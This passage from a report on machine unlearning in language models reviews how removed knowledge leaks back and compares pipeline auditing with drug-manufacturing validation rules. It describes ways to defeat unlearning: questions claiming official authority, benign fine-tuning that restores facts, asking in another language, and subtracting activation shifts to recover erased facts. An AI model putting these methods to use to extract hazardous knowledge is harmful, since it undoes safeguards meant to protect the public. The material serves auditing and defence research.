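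Their explanation is that WHP changes the model's outputs but leaves the routes to the fact intact, so well-connected facts stay easiest to reach. Gradient ascent changes the weights that many target facts share, and well-connected facts depend on those weights most. If this is right, a corpus that connects the target more densely makes WHP less effective and gradient ascent more effective, so an auditor can't treat density as a risk without knowing the unlearning method.

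The evidence for the second half is mixed. A correlation of −0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation in answers. To test causation, Shah and colleagues rewrote questions to raise or lower their scores, for example by replacing a pronoun with a character's name. After WHP, raising the score increased correct answers from 11% to 69%, and lowering it reduced them from 74% to 12%. After GA+KL the effect was reversed, with correct answers falling from 13% to 4% when the score was raised and rising from 37% to 62% when it was lowered.

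The WHP result may only mean that questions with more names give more clues. Clues can't explain the GA+KL result, but there the high-scoring questions began at 37% and the low-scoring ones at 13%, the reverse of what a negative correlation predicts. Questions that claimed official authority also had the highest average scores, and they raised recall after GA+KL for both subjects on all four models. The sign of the correlation under gradient ascent seems to depend on which questions one compares.

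The study also compared model sizes. The measure was the rise in correct answers when a question claims authority, divided by the score on the plain question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the plain question first.

| Model | Harry Potter after GA+KL | Senators after WHP |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 4.3 → 20.7 | 6.0 → 5.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 9.0 → 25.3 | 6.0 → 8.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 → 33.0 | 38.0 → 43.0 |
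| Llama 2 13B | 16.0 → 31.7 | 30.3 → 48.7 |

On Harry Potter, larger models recovered less by this measure, with correlations of −0.92 for WHP and −0.96 for GA+KL. On the senators, they recovered more after WHP (0.87), and there was hardly any trend after GA+KL (−0.12). With four models, a correlation must exceed 0.95 in absolute value to pass the usual 5% test, and only the −0.96 does. That correlation results from the choice of denominator. The gain in that case was 16 or 17 points at every model size, and it looks smaller for larger models only because they already answered more of the plain questions, so in absolute terms they leaked more.

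The models also come from different families and were trained on different text. Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B are almost the same size, yet after WHP they answered 6% and 38% of the plain questions about senators, respectively. Llama 3.1 may have known more about senators before unlearning, so this isn't a clean comparison, but a change of training corpus could easily matter as much as a change of size here.

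The subject mattered at least as much. On the largest model, WHP, which was developed around a set of novels, cut correct answers to real-world questions about senators only from 55.5% to 50.6%, while GA+KL cut them to 29.4%. Shah and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict, before any unlearning, which questions would still draw out the fact after it. Given one question that would and one that wouldn't, the classifier ranked them correctly about 83% of the time. It transferred only partly from one subject to the other, so a developer would want to refit it for a new subject.

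### What the filter and the forget set miss

A data filter is a trained model, and it can misclassify text unlike its training data. Rathi and Radford used classifiers with 224 million parameters to flag medical text and reported their F1 scores. F1 combines the share of flagged text that is medical with the share of medical text that is flagged, and a perfect classifier scores 1. The token classifier scored 0.856 on a mixture of academic papers and web pages and 0.894 on web pages alone. The document classifier scored 0.922 on the mixture and 0.941 on web pages alone.

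These figures apply to one corpus, FineWeb-Edu, the educational web text on which Rathi and Radford trained their models. They chose the filtering cut-off that gave the best F1 on a sample of this text, and they improved the classifier by pretraining it partly on the same text. A developer who applies the filter to a general web crawl or to computer code would need to measure its accuracy again and probably move the cut-off. A higher F1 doesn't necessarily mean a better filter, since token filtering removed medical ability with less damage to other abilities than document filtering did, despite its lower F1.

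Rathi and Radford tested how label errors affect filtering by flipping token labels at random and training models of up to 521 million parameters on the result. Their best classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, and flipping one label in ten raises this to about 19%. Even small increases in error made filtering much less effective, though the effect levelled off when the labels were already poor. These random errors were spread evenly across the data, whereas a filter applied to an unfamiliar corpus probably mislabels whole kinds of document, and those documents might teach a model more than the same number of scattered tokens.

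One remedy is to lower the cut-off so that the filter removes nearly all the medical text, along with a good deal of harmless text. Rathi and Radford found that, at large enough scale, this brought models closer to the best trade-off between losing medical ability and keeping other abilities, but made them worse in general. Another remedy is to relabel the new corpus, which is hard when good labels are scarce. A token classifier trained on labels from a much weaker one outperformed it, but a document classifier trained this way did worse than the one that supplied its labels. Selective gradient masking should be less affected when labels miss some text, because little of the information in that text leaked into the rest of the network.

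A forget set can become outdated when the training data change. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Forgetting Similar Samples*, tested unlearning when the training data contain many samples similar to the ones to remove. On four data sets of images and text, most methods removed less of the samples' influence than they should have. Retraining from scratch without those samples also fell short, because the model can still learn from the similar ones that remain. If a new corpus has more of these than the old one, unlearning the same forget set removes less of its influence.

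The developer might instead generate a new forget set for each model. *From Domains to Instances* (2026) argues that the model being unlearned should generate this text itself. According to the paper, the direction of an unlearning update gets closer to the ideal as the synthetic text gets closer to what the model learned, and text from a different model, with different training data, is generally further away. By this argument, the old model's forget set is a poor choice for its successor. However, self-generated text may miss knowledge that the model has but rarely writes down unprompted.

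### Unlearning in one language, testing in another

Translation is a good test of coverage because the same fact can appear in words that share almost nothing with the forget set. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, translated TOFU from English into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They taught Qwen2.5-7B facts about TOFU's invented authors in one language, then trained it in the same or another language to answer "I don't know" to questions about 1% of these authors. A separate model judged whether each answer stated the same fact as the correct one. The table gives the results, on a scale of 0 to 100, for questions in the language in which the model learned the facts.

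| Language of learning | Score before unlearning | Change after unlearning in that language | After unlearning in English | After unlearning in the other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | as left | −7 to −17 |
| Chinese | 82 | −77 | 0 | +2 to +6 |
| German | 90 | −86 | −41 | −3 to −10 |
| Russian | 95 | −90 | −10 | −3 to −11 |
| Turkish | 99 | −95 | −55 | −16 to −29 |

Unlearning worked almost perfectly in the language the model had learned the information in, but unlearning in any other language usually left most of the knowledge in place. Transfer was also asymmetric. Unlearning in English reduced knowledge learned in Turkish by 55 points, while unlearning in Turkish reduced knowledge learned in English by only 16 ± 13 points. Unlearning seemed to transfer better between languages with a shared script or language family. Results on Gemma2-9B, and with gradient ascent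 and NPO, followed the same pattern.

An English forget set may suffice for a model trained on a mostly English corpus but fail for a successor trained on much more Chinese. The experiment is a little artificial, since each model learned each fact in a single language from a few sentences, while models normally learn about virology from text in many languages. It is unclear how that difference would change the transfer.

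Checks of what a model knows need the same care, because the language of the answer can change the score. A model that had learned facts in English scored 11 when Xiang and colleagues asked about them in German, but 61 points higher when they told it to answer in English. A tester who expected German answers would have concluded that the model knew almost nothing.

Xiang and colleagues also recovered removed facts without retraining. They made the model unlearn facts about a different group of authors, recorded how this shifted its activations, and subtracted that shift from the first unlearned model's activations while it answered. This restored about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. They tuned the strength of the correction on the removed facts, so these figures are upper limits on what an attacker could recover this way. But the shift itself came from other authors and,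 in the main experiment, only from English questions, and subtracting it still restored facts in all five languages.

### Training after unlearning

Developers rarely release a model straight after unlearning. They tune it to follow instructions, adapt it for customers and update it with newer text. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, removed the WMDP biology material from Zephyr-7B with NPO and RMU, then fine-tuned the results on school mathematics or on sorting news stories by topic. Neither task relates to weapons, but accuracy on the biology questions rose again as training continued. RMU removed more than NPO at first, but its effect wore off sooner.

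In a similar case, Klochkov (2025, *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models*) unlearned a set of BBC news articles from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and then fine-tuned it on Magpie, a collection of general instructions and answers that is unlikely to overlap with the articles.

| Measure | Original model | Trained without the articles | After unlearning | After Magpie |
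|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about the articles | 64.2 | 33.1 | 40.2 | 58.1 |
| Reciting the articles | 56.3 | 21.8 | 12.3 | 14.3 |
| MMLU | 40.0 | not measured | 33.2 | 40.8 |

Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data restored about three-quarters of the lost ability to answer questions but hardly any of the ability to recite. That might still be acceptable when certifying the pipeline for copyright, but it should not be when the concern is hazardous knowledge. Klochkov concludes that the knowledge was still in the weights. The experiment lacks a control that applies the same Magpie fine-tuning to the model trained without the articles, to see whether its score of 33.1 also rises.

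*Rethinking Benign Relearning* attributes some of this recovery to the form of sentences. Its experiments removed ten TOFU authors from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and then fine-tuned it on one of two harmless sets. The first set contained questions about other details of the same ten authors. The second contained questions about the full names of different authors, in the same wording as the questions whose answers the model had forgotten. Similarity of wording, based on the number of single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into another, was 0.23 for the first set and 0.45 for the second. The second set brought back the forgotten names more strongly with all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, it restored names within a few updates, while the first set brought back nothing.

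Unlearning had mostly suppressed the stock phrase "The full name of the author is" and had less effect on the name that follows it, so any data that restored the phrase also restored the name. Paraphrasing the forget set before unlearning reduced the similarity to 0.22, and after 50 steps of unlearning the names no longer returned. However, TOFU's questions are unusually uniform, whereas knowledge from pretraining doesn't come in one template. The paper also repeats an earlier comparison in which closely related text had seemed to restore the most unlearned knowledge. With the same number of training steps for every data set, most of that advantage disappeared, and on a Harry Potter benchmark even "Lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much.

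Synthetic data can have the same effect. The paper describes an experiment in which Hu and colleagues unlearned a passage of a Harry Potter novel and then fine-tuned the model on character descriptions written by GPT. The descriptions contained only general facts about the characters, yet the model reproduced the passage. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a theory of such cases, in which unlearning lowers the chance of the target text but leaves the structure that produced it intact. The theory covers knowledge learned in fine-tuning but not in pretraining, and knowledge from pretraining is the harder case for an auditor.

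Training on harmless data doesn't always undo unlearning. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), models stayed well below their original accuracy on the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions after further training on Wikitext, possibly because the text came from the retain set. The models had trained on such text throughout unlearning, so they had little left to learn from it and their weights may have moved less. Testing durability only with retain-set text could easily make unlearning look more durable than it is.

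Some methods try to prepare the model for later training. Wang and colleagues add a penalty to the usual unlearning loss ℓᵤ:

$$\min_\theta \; \ell_u(\theta) + \lambda \left\lVert \nabla_w\, \ell(w \circ \theta;\, D) \right\rVert^2_{w=1}$$

D is a fine-tuning data set that can be unrelated to the target, and w is a dummy multiplier on the model's output. The penalty is small when rescaling the output would not improve the model on D, which roughly indicates that training on D would not move the weights far. With a single data set in the penalty, the method kept the target suppressed about 23% better than RMU on average over six fine-tuning tasks.

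A model can also resist relearning because it has become poor at learning anything. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) warns that a low relearning score can hide this, and proposes a method that reduced recovery of the target while improving the learning of new tasks. Its relearning attacks mostly trained small added matrices instead of the full weights. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), which studies models of linked facts rather than language models, gives an unlearned model and a retrained one the same later update and compares them. Klochkov's experiment lacked this control.

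Later unlearning requests are another source of change. In *PULSE*, five rounds of unlearning on the same model destroyed almost all its general ability. *ICU-Bench* (2026) ran 100 removal tasks in sequence on models that handle images and text, and retested the first task throughout. With some methods, accuracy on the first task's material fell and then partly recovered as later requests came in, while the model gradually lost knowledge it should have kept. Klochkov, by contrast, found that two methods handled successive requests well on the news benchmark.

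All of these studies used short runs of further training. A developer who continues pretraining on a newer web crawl uses far more text, some of which may contain the target material. The model would then relearn that material, however durable the unlearning was, unless the developer also filtered the new text. Nobody has yet measured how accurate such a filter would be on that crawl.

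## What drug and device makers do when a validated process changes

Drug makers regularly face a similar problem, such as when a factory moves a tablet to a larger mixer or buys an ingredient from a new supplier. They have to decide whether the old evidence still applies to the product, and regulators have written detailed rules for that decision. Some of these rules carry over quite well to unlearning. Others assume that the factory makes many batches and that every batch is meant to be the same product, and neither is true of an unlearning pipeline.

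### Three stages instead of three batches

In 1987 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a guideline that asked manufacturers to repeat a process enough times to show that it was reproducible and to measure how much successive runs differed. It didn't specify how many runs were enough, but the industry settled on three. In *Process Validation*, Yang describes the usual test as three consecutive commercial-scale batches that met quality standards, and objects that three successes don't establish how likely later batches are to pass.

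The arithmetic supports this objection. A process that makes a good batch only 80% of the time will make three in a row about half the time (0.8³ = 0.512). At 95% confidence, three successes out of three rule out only success rates below 37%. Showing a rate of at least 90% by counting successes alone would take 29 batches without a failure. An auditor who has seen an unlearning pipeline work on three models knows about as little about its success rate, and the three models probably come from one family.

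FDA's *Process Validation* (2011) replaced the 1987 guideline, and FDA still lists it as final. It treats validation as continuing from process design through commercial production. Manufacturers don't have to follow the guidance, but they are legally required to validate their processes. Under US law, a drug is adulterated if its maker departs from good manufacturing practice, even if the drug itself has no defect.

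In the design stage, the maker finds out which inputs matter. It varies several inputs together in experiments, because inputs can interact, and uses the results to justify a permitted range for each. Much of this work happens at laboratory or pilot scale, so FDA asks makers to understand how closely the small-scale process represents the commercial one.

In the qualification stage, the maker first checks the building and equipment, then makes commercial batches under a written protocol that sets the conditions, tests, acceptance criteria, number of samples and statistical methods in advance. The staff who will normally run the process make these batches, and the maker can't leave out an unfavorable result without a documented scientific reason. The maker can normally start selling the product only after this stage succeeds. Continued process verification then lasts as long as the product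 is on the market.

Nearly all published research on unlearning is process design. Dang and colleagues, for example, tested RMU at successive layers and mapped where it works, as a drug maker would map mixing speeds. Almost none of the research covers the qualification stage, since the experiments on model size stopped far short of the largest commercial models. FDA wants drug makers to base the decision to start selling on commercial-scale batches, with smaller batches as additional support. By that standard, an auditor could not qualify a pipeline for a 400-billion-parameter model from results on a 7-billion-parameter one.

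The FDA doesn't usually expect a maker to explore the whole operating range at commercial scale if the design data already cover it. A model developer could similarly keep costs manageable by trying many settings on small models, then running the complete pipeline, with every check, at the size it intends to release.

The 2011 guidance also allows for processes that adjust themselves. Instruments measure the material as it is made, and a control loop changes the conditions to keep the output constant. Validation then concentrates on the measuring system and the loop. Di Gennaro and colleagues' stopping rule is a simple control of this kind, since it relies on a measurement on the forget set. An auditor of such a pipeline would mainly need to know whether that measurement still means the same thing on the new model.

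Regulators differ slightly on how many batches a maker needs to validate a process. The engineering society ISPE notes that FDA sets no number and expects enough batches to measure the variation between them. The European Commission's *Annex 15* (2015), part of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice, accepts three consecutive batches as a general minimum. Under *Annex 15*, makers may justify a different number, and they may have to add data from later batches.

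### Recording a change and deciding its class

Change control begins with a written proposal. Under Annex 15, a maker needs procedures for any planned change that may affect quality, including changes to starting materials, equipment, premises, batch size and test methods. Staff assess the risk and plan any new validation. The people responsible review the supporting data before they approve the change, and where appropriate someone checks afterwards whether it worked.

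FDA asks for a description of the change, a reason for it, an implementation plan and the approval of the quality unit, the department with authority over quality. *Process Validation* (Hamandi, 2023), a training talk by an FDA official, adds that the team reviewing a proposed change should include people who know the process and should judge the proposal by criteria set beforehand.

For some changes the maker's own approval is not enough. The eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*, in the US government's online edition of its regulations, sorts changes by their potential to harm the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency. (An NDA is a new drug application.)

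| Class | Potential for harm | What the maker must do | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Substantial | File a supplement to the application and wait for approval before selling | New formulation; new sterilisation method; new cell line for a protein drug |
| Moderate | Moderate | File a supplement at least 30 days before selling, or in some cases sell as soon as FDA receives it | Equipment of a different design for a protein drug, with the method unchanged; an extra quality test |
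| Minor | Minimal | Describe the change in the next annual report | Equipment of the same design; a longer expiry date based on full shelf-life data |

Whatever the class of a change, the maker has to assess its effects before selling the product. A supplement must describe the maker's studies of the change and include their data. The maker proposes the class, but FDA can reply within 30 days that a change filed as moderate needs approval first. According to Niles (2025), when a maker files several changes together, the strictest class among them applies. This matters for unlearning because a new model often differs in size, architecture and training data at once.

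A change's class depends on its possible effect on the product, so someone must already know which changes are dangerous. FDA's *Recommendations on Scale-Up and Postapproval Changes Guidances for Industry* (2026) traces this knowledge to workshops and FDA-sponsored research in the 1990s. Congress wrote the approach into law in 1997, and the rule followed in 2004.

Unlearning has no comparable body of knowledge yet, and guesses about the effect of a change can be wrong. In Dang and colleagues' experiments, swapping one retain set for another, a seemingly minor change, was enough to make unlearning fail at most layers.

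Some changes are too large for this scheme. Under the eCFR, a drug maker whose application relies partly on studies by others cannot use a supplement to get approval for a different active ingredient or dosage form, though it can for a different strength. A larger model with the same design and training recipe is perhaps like a new strength. A mixture-of-experts model trained on a new corpus is closer to a different drug, and calling it a "change" to a certified product would understate the evidence it needs.

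A maker's existing tests can also miss a problem introduced by a process change. In mid-2018, regulators learned that some sartans, a class of blood-pressure drugs, contained N-nitrosamines, which probably cause cancer. At one supplier, an earlier change in the chemical synthesis had created the impurity, and the routine purity tests weren't designed to detect it. The European Medicines Agency's *Concept paper on the revision of the guidelines on Good Manufacturing Practice* (2026) lists insufficient knowledge of the process and product as one cause.

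EMA plans to make Annex 15, which is now optional for makers of active substances, mandatory for them. It has scheduled the draft for December 2026 and publication for April 2028. The 2015 text applies until then.

The same could happen with unlearning tests written for dense models, because they don't examine the routing in a mixture-of-experts model.

### Scaling up beyond ten times the tested batch

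The most exact American rules on scale are in FDA's *Immediate Release Solid Oral Dosage Forms Scale-Up and Postapproval Changes* (1995), known as SUPAC-IR, which covers ordinary tablets and capsules. Makers measure a change in scale from the pilot batch or biobatch, the batch on which they based their original evidence. A pilot batch must generally be at least a tenth of full production or 100,000 units, whichever is larger.

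| Evidence | Up to 10 times the tested batch | More than 10 times |
|---|---|---|
| Normal release tests | Yes | Yes |
| Stability | One batch in long-term storage | The same, plus one batch with three months of accelerated data |
| Dissolution | Release test only | Full profile compared with the old product |
| Study in people | No | No |
| Filing | Annual report | Supplement, with long-term stability data in the annual report |

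Both columns assume the same equipment design, procedures and formulation. Accelerated stability data come from storing a batch in harsher conditions than normal so that it deteriorates sooner. The nearest equivalent for an unlearned model is to fine-tune it on harmless data and test it again, as Klochkov did with general instructions.

The factor of ten doesn't transfer to models, because a larger model is a different product, while a larger batch contains the same tablets. In Kwon and colleagues' experiment, a fixed recipe removed less from a 13-billion-parameter model than from a 7-billion-parameter one, a less than twofold increase in size. It would still be useful to set in advance a multiple beyond which a maker must provide more evidence, and to measure that multiple from the batch the maker tested, not from the last one it sold, as this scheme does.

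SUPAC-IR treats ingredients the same way. A maker may adjust the amount of binder, which holds a tablet together, by up to 0.5% of the tablet's weight as a minor change. A second 0.5% change in the same direction doesn't count as minor, because FDA measures the total change from the approved target. Without a similar rule for unlearning, a developer could extend a certificate from a 7-billion-parameter model to one with 13 billion, then 30 billion, then 70 billion, and call each step small.

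Process changes are tiered in a similar way. A manufacturer can report a change in mixing time in its annual report if the new time is within the validated range. A time outside that range requires a supplement and a dissolution profile. A new type of process, such as pressing dry powder instead of wetting it into granules first, normally requires a bioequivalence study, which compares how people absorb the old and new versions. For unlearning, the corresponding changes might be moving a setting within its tested range, moving it outside that range, and switching to a new removal method.

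The dissolution profile is the most interesting of these tests, because it compares whole curves. The laboratory measures the percentage of drug dissolved at several times, usually from 15 to 120 minutes. With R for the old product, T for the new one and n time points, the similarity factor is

$$f_2 = 50 \log_{10}\left\{100\left[1+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(R_t-T_t)^2\right]^{-1/2}\right\}$$

Identical curves score 100, and FDA takes a score between 50 and 100 to suggest that the curves are similar. If the new product differs by 10 percentage points at every time point, the score is 49.9, just below that range.

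Relearning also produces a curve, of accuracy on the removed facts against the amount of further training. Its shape matters, as the quick recovery of Rathi and Radford's RMU model showed. An agreed limit on the distance between two relearning curves would detect a quick recovery that a single score would miss. The f₂ formula would need changing, because it penalises slower and faster curves equally, and only faster relearning is a problem. Nobody has established how large a gap is acceptable.

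FDA still lists the 1995 guidance as final, but it is reconsidering the whole series. In its March 2026 notice, FDA said the risk-based principle remained relevant but some recommendations might conflict with newer international guidelines. FDA (2026) reopened the comment period in June.

### Comparability studies and protocols agreed in advance

Protein drugs are harder to characterise than tablets, because living cells make them and small changes in the process can alter the molecule in ways that are difficult to detect. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and companies agree on common guidelines, addressed this in its 2004 guideline Q5E. Under Q5E, a maker that changes its process compares the product before and after the change. The two versions must be highly similar but need not be identical, and the maker must know enough to predict that any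 remaining differences won't harm safety or efficacy. The comparison starts with laboratory tests and goes on to animal or human studies only if those leave doubt.

Before-and-after comparison fits unlearning well if the pipeline changes but the model doesn't. A developer that replaces its forget set or updates its training software can run the old and new pipelines on the same original model and compare residual knowledge, ease of relearning and retained utility. When the model changes, there is no "before" version of the new product, so the developer needs another reference, such as a model of the same size trained on filtered data.

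It is also hard to predict consequences from test scores. The maker of a protein drug can often use years of clinical experience to judge whether a small difference matters to patients, but nobody has comparable data linking, say, four extra points on WMDP to what a malicious user could do.

Drug makers can also settle the tests before they make a change. Under US federal regulations (eCFR), an applicant may submit a protocol setting out the studies and acceptance criteria for a specified type of change. If FDA approves it, a later change of that type may move to a lighter class, because following the protocol reduces the risk. ICH Q12, finished in 2019, describes an international version of this practice, in which the maker obtains approval for the plan, then carries out the change and reports the results.

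Q12 also introduced "established conditions", the details of a process that a maker can't change without telling the regulator. The maker handles other details within its own quality system. FDA notes that more thorough development work can inform how many conditions there are and how strict they must be. In an unlearning certificate, the method for choosing RMU's scale c would be an established condition, but the value chosen for a particular model would not. A developer that had shown the order of training examples made no difference could leave that order off the list.

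Of all these tools, the agreed protocol is probably the easiest to adopt for unlearning, and the FDA already accepts something similar for medical devices that use AI. It would stop a developer from choosing its tests after seeing the results, and would let the auditor raise many of its objections well before launch. It works only for changes that both sides can describe beforehand, such as a model twice the size in the same family, and would hardly work for an architecture that doesn't exist yet.

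### Bracketing

Bracketing means testing only the extremes of a range. European Commission guidance allows it for strengths, batch sizes and pack sizes, on the assumption that results at both ends hold for everything between them. Suppose a maker presses tablets of 50, 100, 200 and 400 milligrams from the same granulated powder. At three batches per strength, full validation takes 12 batches and bracketing takes six.

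The conditions are fairly strict. The products should have identical or very closely related compositions, and the maker must justify the choice of factors in advance. For a new product, the maker also needs extensive process knowledge and continuing verification. When it moves an existing product to another site, it needs the records of the earlier validation.

Tablets made from one powder differ in little except weight, so a problem that appears only at 200 milligrams would be surprising. Models of different sizes are trained separately and can differ in more than size. Sun and colleagues' middle-sized model leaked more than the smaller and larger ones, and bracketing would miss a case like that. Bracketing can't be used for changes of architecture, because architectures don't fall along a range.

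### When testing the product is not enough

Device makers in the United States follow a separate rule, which changed recently. The old version required them to validate any process whose results they could not fully verify by later inspection and testing. Sterilisation is a standard example, since opening every packet to check for bacteria would ruin the devices. After a change or deviation, makers had to review the process and revalidate it where appropriate.

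FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026), in effect since 2 February 2026, incorporates ISO 13485:2016. The eCFR's *Requirements for a quality management system* obliges makers to document a quality system that complies with that standard. Under ISO 13485, the need for validation still depends on whether later measurement can verify the output. The standard also requires written validation procedures that include criteria for revalidation and the approval of changes. In its *Medical Devices Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024), FDA judged these requirements substantially similar overall to those of the earlier regulation. Makers must therefore still revalidate, but they now have to state in their procedures what would trigger revalidation.

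Unlearning seems to be one of the processes that later testing can't fully verify. Deeb and Roger's retraining test showed that a model may pass an ordinary test only because the test is weak. Device makers would conclude that the developer must both validate the process and test the product. Thudi and colleagues, for different reasons, argued for certifying only the procedure.

Removing something that is hard to detect is also an everyday task in drug factories. Between products, staff must clean the equipment so that traces of one drug don't end up in the next. In Annex 15, cleaning validation is documented evidence that a procedure reproducibly brings residues below a set limit. Several of its rules would suit an unlearning auditor with hardly any rewording:

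- The maker must show that its sampling method can recover residue from every surface that it samples. For unlearning, this means first showing that the test finds the knowledge in a model known to have it.
- A visual check for cleanliness is important but generally not sufficient alone. Refusing direct questions is a similar surface check.
- Cleaning and retesting until the result is acceptable doesn't count as validation. A developer that tries 50 settings and reports the one that passes has done much the same, unless it tests the chosen model again with fresh questions.
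- If the maker validates on a worst-case product, it must justify the choice and assess each new product that arrives at the site.

Makers base the cleaning limit on toxicology data showing how much of a drug is harmless in the next patient's tablet. Unlearning has no comparable data on how much dangerous knowledge a model can safely retain, and the pass marks in published work are mostly the score expected from guessing.

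Virus removal is an even closer parallel. Protein drugs can pick up viruses from living cells, and a finished vial may contain too few to measure. Laboratories therefore add a known amount of virus to a small-scale copy of a process step and measure how much survives. FDA wants the quality unit to oversee such studies even at small scale, and asks for particular attention to process limits when a maker can't readily measure a product attribute.

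TOFU's invented authors serve the same purpose as the added virus. The method is reliable only to the extent that the planted material resembles the real contamination, which is why Deeb and Roger distrust tests on fine-tuned facts.

### Control charts and capability indices

Continued process verification means collecting and analysing data from routine runs. FDA recommends that someone trained in statistics design the plan, and that manufacturers keep sampling at the level used in the qualification stage until they have enough data to estimate normal variation. The plan should catch unintended changes without overreacting to single events.

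The usual tool is a control chart, which plots one measurement from each batch in order. Hamandi shows charts of the strength of 30 lots made over a year, and uses a specification of 90% to 110% in a separate example. Suppose the 30 lots average 101% with a standard deviation of 2 points. The control limits usually lie three standard deviations either side of the mean, here at 95% and 107%. A lot at 108% would meet the specification and could be sold, but it would be unusual for this process, so the maker should look for a cause.

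A capability index measures how comfortably the process fits within its specification. The most common one is

$$C_{pk} = \frac{\min(U-\mu,\; \mu-L)}{3\sigma} = \frac{\min(110-101,\; 101-90)}{3 \times 2} = 1.5$$

where U and L are the upper and lower specification limits, μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. Many firms look for at least 1.33. If the standard deviation doubled to 4 points, the index would fall to 0.75, and about 1.5% of lots would miss the specification, assuming a normal distribution.

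Such an estimate needs a fair number of runs. With 30 lots, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is about 1.6 to 2.7 points, which puts the index between 1.1 and 1.9 if the mean is known exactly. With four lots and the same observed values, the interval is 1.1 to 7.5 points and the index is between 0.4 and 2.6, a range that includes both very poor and excellent processes.

A chart also needs time to reveal a change. If the mean shifts by one and a half standard deviations, each later lot has about a 7% chance of falling outside the limits, so the chart takes 15 lots on average to detect the shift. A factory making 30 lots a year would notice in about six months. A developer that runs its unlearning pipeline four times a year would need nearly four years, and would probably have replaced the model family by then.

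Differences between the models are a bigger problem than the number of runs. All 30 lots in the factory are meant to have the same strength, so the spread between them reflects the process. If a developer charted the biology scores of a 7-billion-parameter dense model, a 70-billion-parameter one and a mixture-of-experts model, most of the spread might reflect the models. The chart could not show whether a bad score meant that the pipeline had deteriorated or that the model was harder to unlearn from.

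Factories that make many products in small numbers often plot each result as a deviation from that product's target. A developer could likewise plot the gap between each unlearned model and a reference model of the same size, but the chart would be valid only if the gaps varied by similar amounts on different models. Running the pipeline several times on one model with different random seeds would show how repeatable it is on that model, but not how it would behave on the next one.

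The many measurements available within a run, such as activation lengths or the share of tokens sent to each expert, could reveal trouble early. But hundreds of measurements from one run are not equivalent to hundreds of batches. Control charts would perhaps be most useful to a developer that lets customers fine-tune one unlearned model. It could retest every customised version and would soon have a real series of results, though these would track the durability of the unlearning, not the pipeline.

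### Scheduled revalidation and processes that run rarely

Many in the drug industry hold that repeating validation every few years is unnecessary if data from every batch show that an unchanged process is under control. European regulators largely accepted this. The trade article *New EU GMP Annex 15 Revision published* reports that the 2015 revision left out regular revalidation completely. But EMA says in its guideline that process validation should not be viewed as a one-off event, so manufacturers are still expected to keep monitoring.

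Under Annex 15, the maker verifies the process throughout the product's life, under an approved protocol with a written report, and watches for small changes that add up. It must evaluate equipment at an appropriate frequency, and justify the interval if it requalifies on a schedule. Hamandi describes periodic requalification of equipment as routine in the United States, at a frequency that depends on how critical the system is. Hamandi also lists an annual product review among the legal requirements. A process change calls for an assessment whenever it occurs.

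Dropping the schedule is sound only if the maker has a steady supply of data. A developer with three or four unlearned models a year, all different, doesn't, so it can't claim the exemption. It also couldn't rely on its record alone, because Annex 15 no longer accepts retrospective validation, in which a maker validates a process from the results of past production. FDA suggests that makers of older drugs start with continued verification, but those makers have the original development work and years of similar batches to draw on.

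Drug regulators have a provision for processes that run rarely. FDA allows concurrent release, in which the maker sells a qualification batch before the full study is complete. The agency expects this to be uncommon and limited to cases such as drugs for rare diseases and radioactive drugs that decay quickly. Each batch must still meet all its release criteria, and the maker must follow complaints closely and act on batches already sold if the study later fails. Annex 15 allows something similar where the benefit to patients is strong.

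For unlearning, the equivalent would be to test each model in full and release it while evidence about the pipeline accumulates. The weak point is what happens to models already released if that evidence reveals a problem. A drug maker can recall a batch, and a company that serves its model through an interface can withdraw or replace it, but a developer that has published the weights cannot. For open models, the full study would have to be finished before release.

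Under the cleaning rules in Annex 15, a maker of medicines for clinical trials may have to verify cleanliness after every batch, alongside the validation, until it has enough data to support a conclusion about the cleaning procedure. A factory may produce only a few batches of these medicines, and each may differ from the last.

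## What current rules and AI developers require when a model changes

Regulators and AI developers have rules for deciding when a changed model needs new evidence. Most of these rules apply when a model becomes more capable or more risky, and nobody wrote them for unlearning. An auditor using them would have to check whether they also cover the changes that make an unlearning pipeline fail.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

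The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to complete a conformity assessment before selling them. The assessment documents that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4), reprinted in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the modified system stays with the customer who already uses it.

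Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, an explanatory paragraph at the front of the Act, a product becomes a new system if its intended purpose changes or if it undergoes any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture.

The definition in Article 3 of the Act is narrower than the recital. It covers only changes that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that affect compliance or alter the intended purpose. If a provider replaces a dense model with a mixture-of-experts model, a possible effect on compliance is enough to require a new assessment under the recital, but the definition requires an actual effect. The provider would then have to do much of the testing that the rule should trigger to find out whether the rule applies. Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding, so the narrower wording would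 probably prevail.

Article 43 also exempts changes to systems that keep learning after release, if the provider determined those changes at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. According to *Recital 128*, such systems automatically adapt how they carry out their functions. A newly trained model that a developer puts through an old unlearning pipeline doesn't fit that description.

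Even a new conformity assessment might not examine what the model has unlearned. The requirements for high-risk systems concern matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight in the intended use, so a tool for screening job applicants could meet all of them while still retaining knowledge of virology. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

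### "Similarly safe or safer" models

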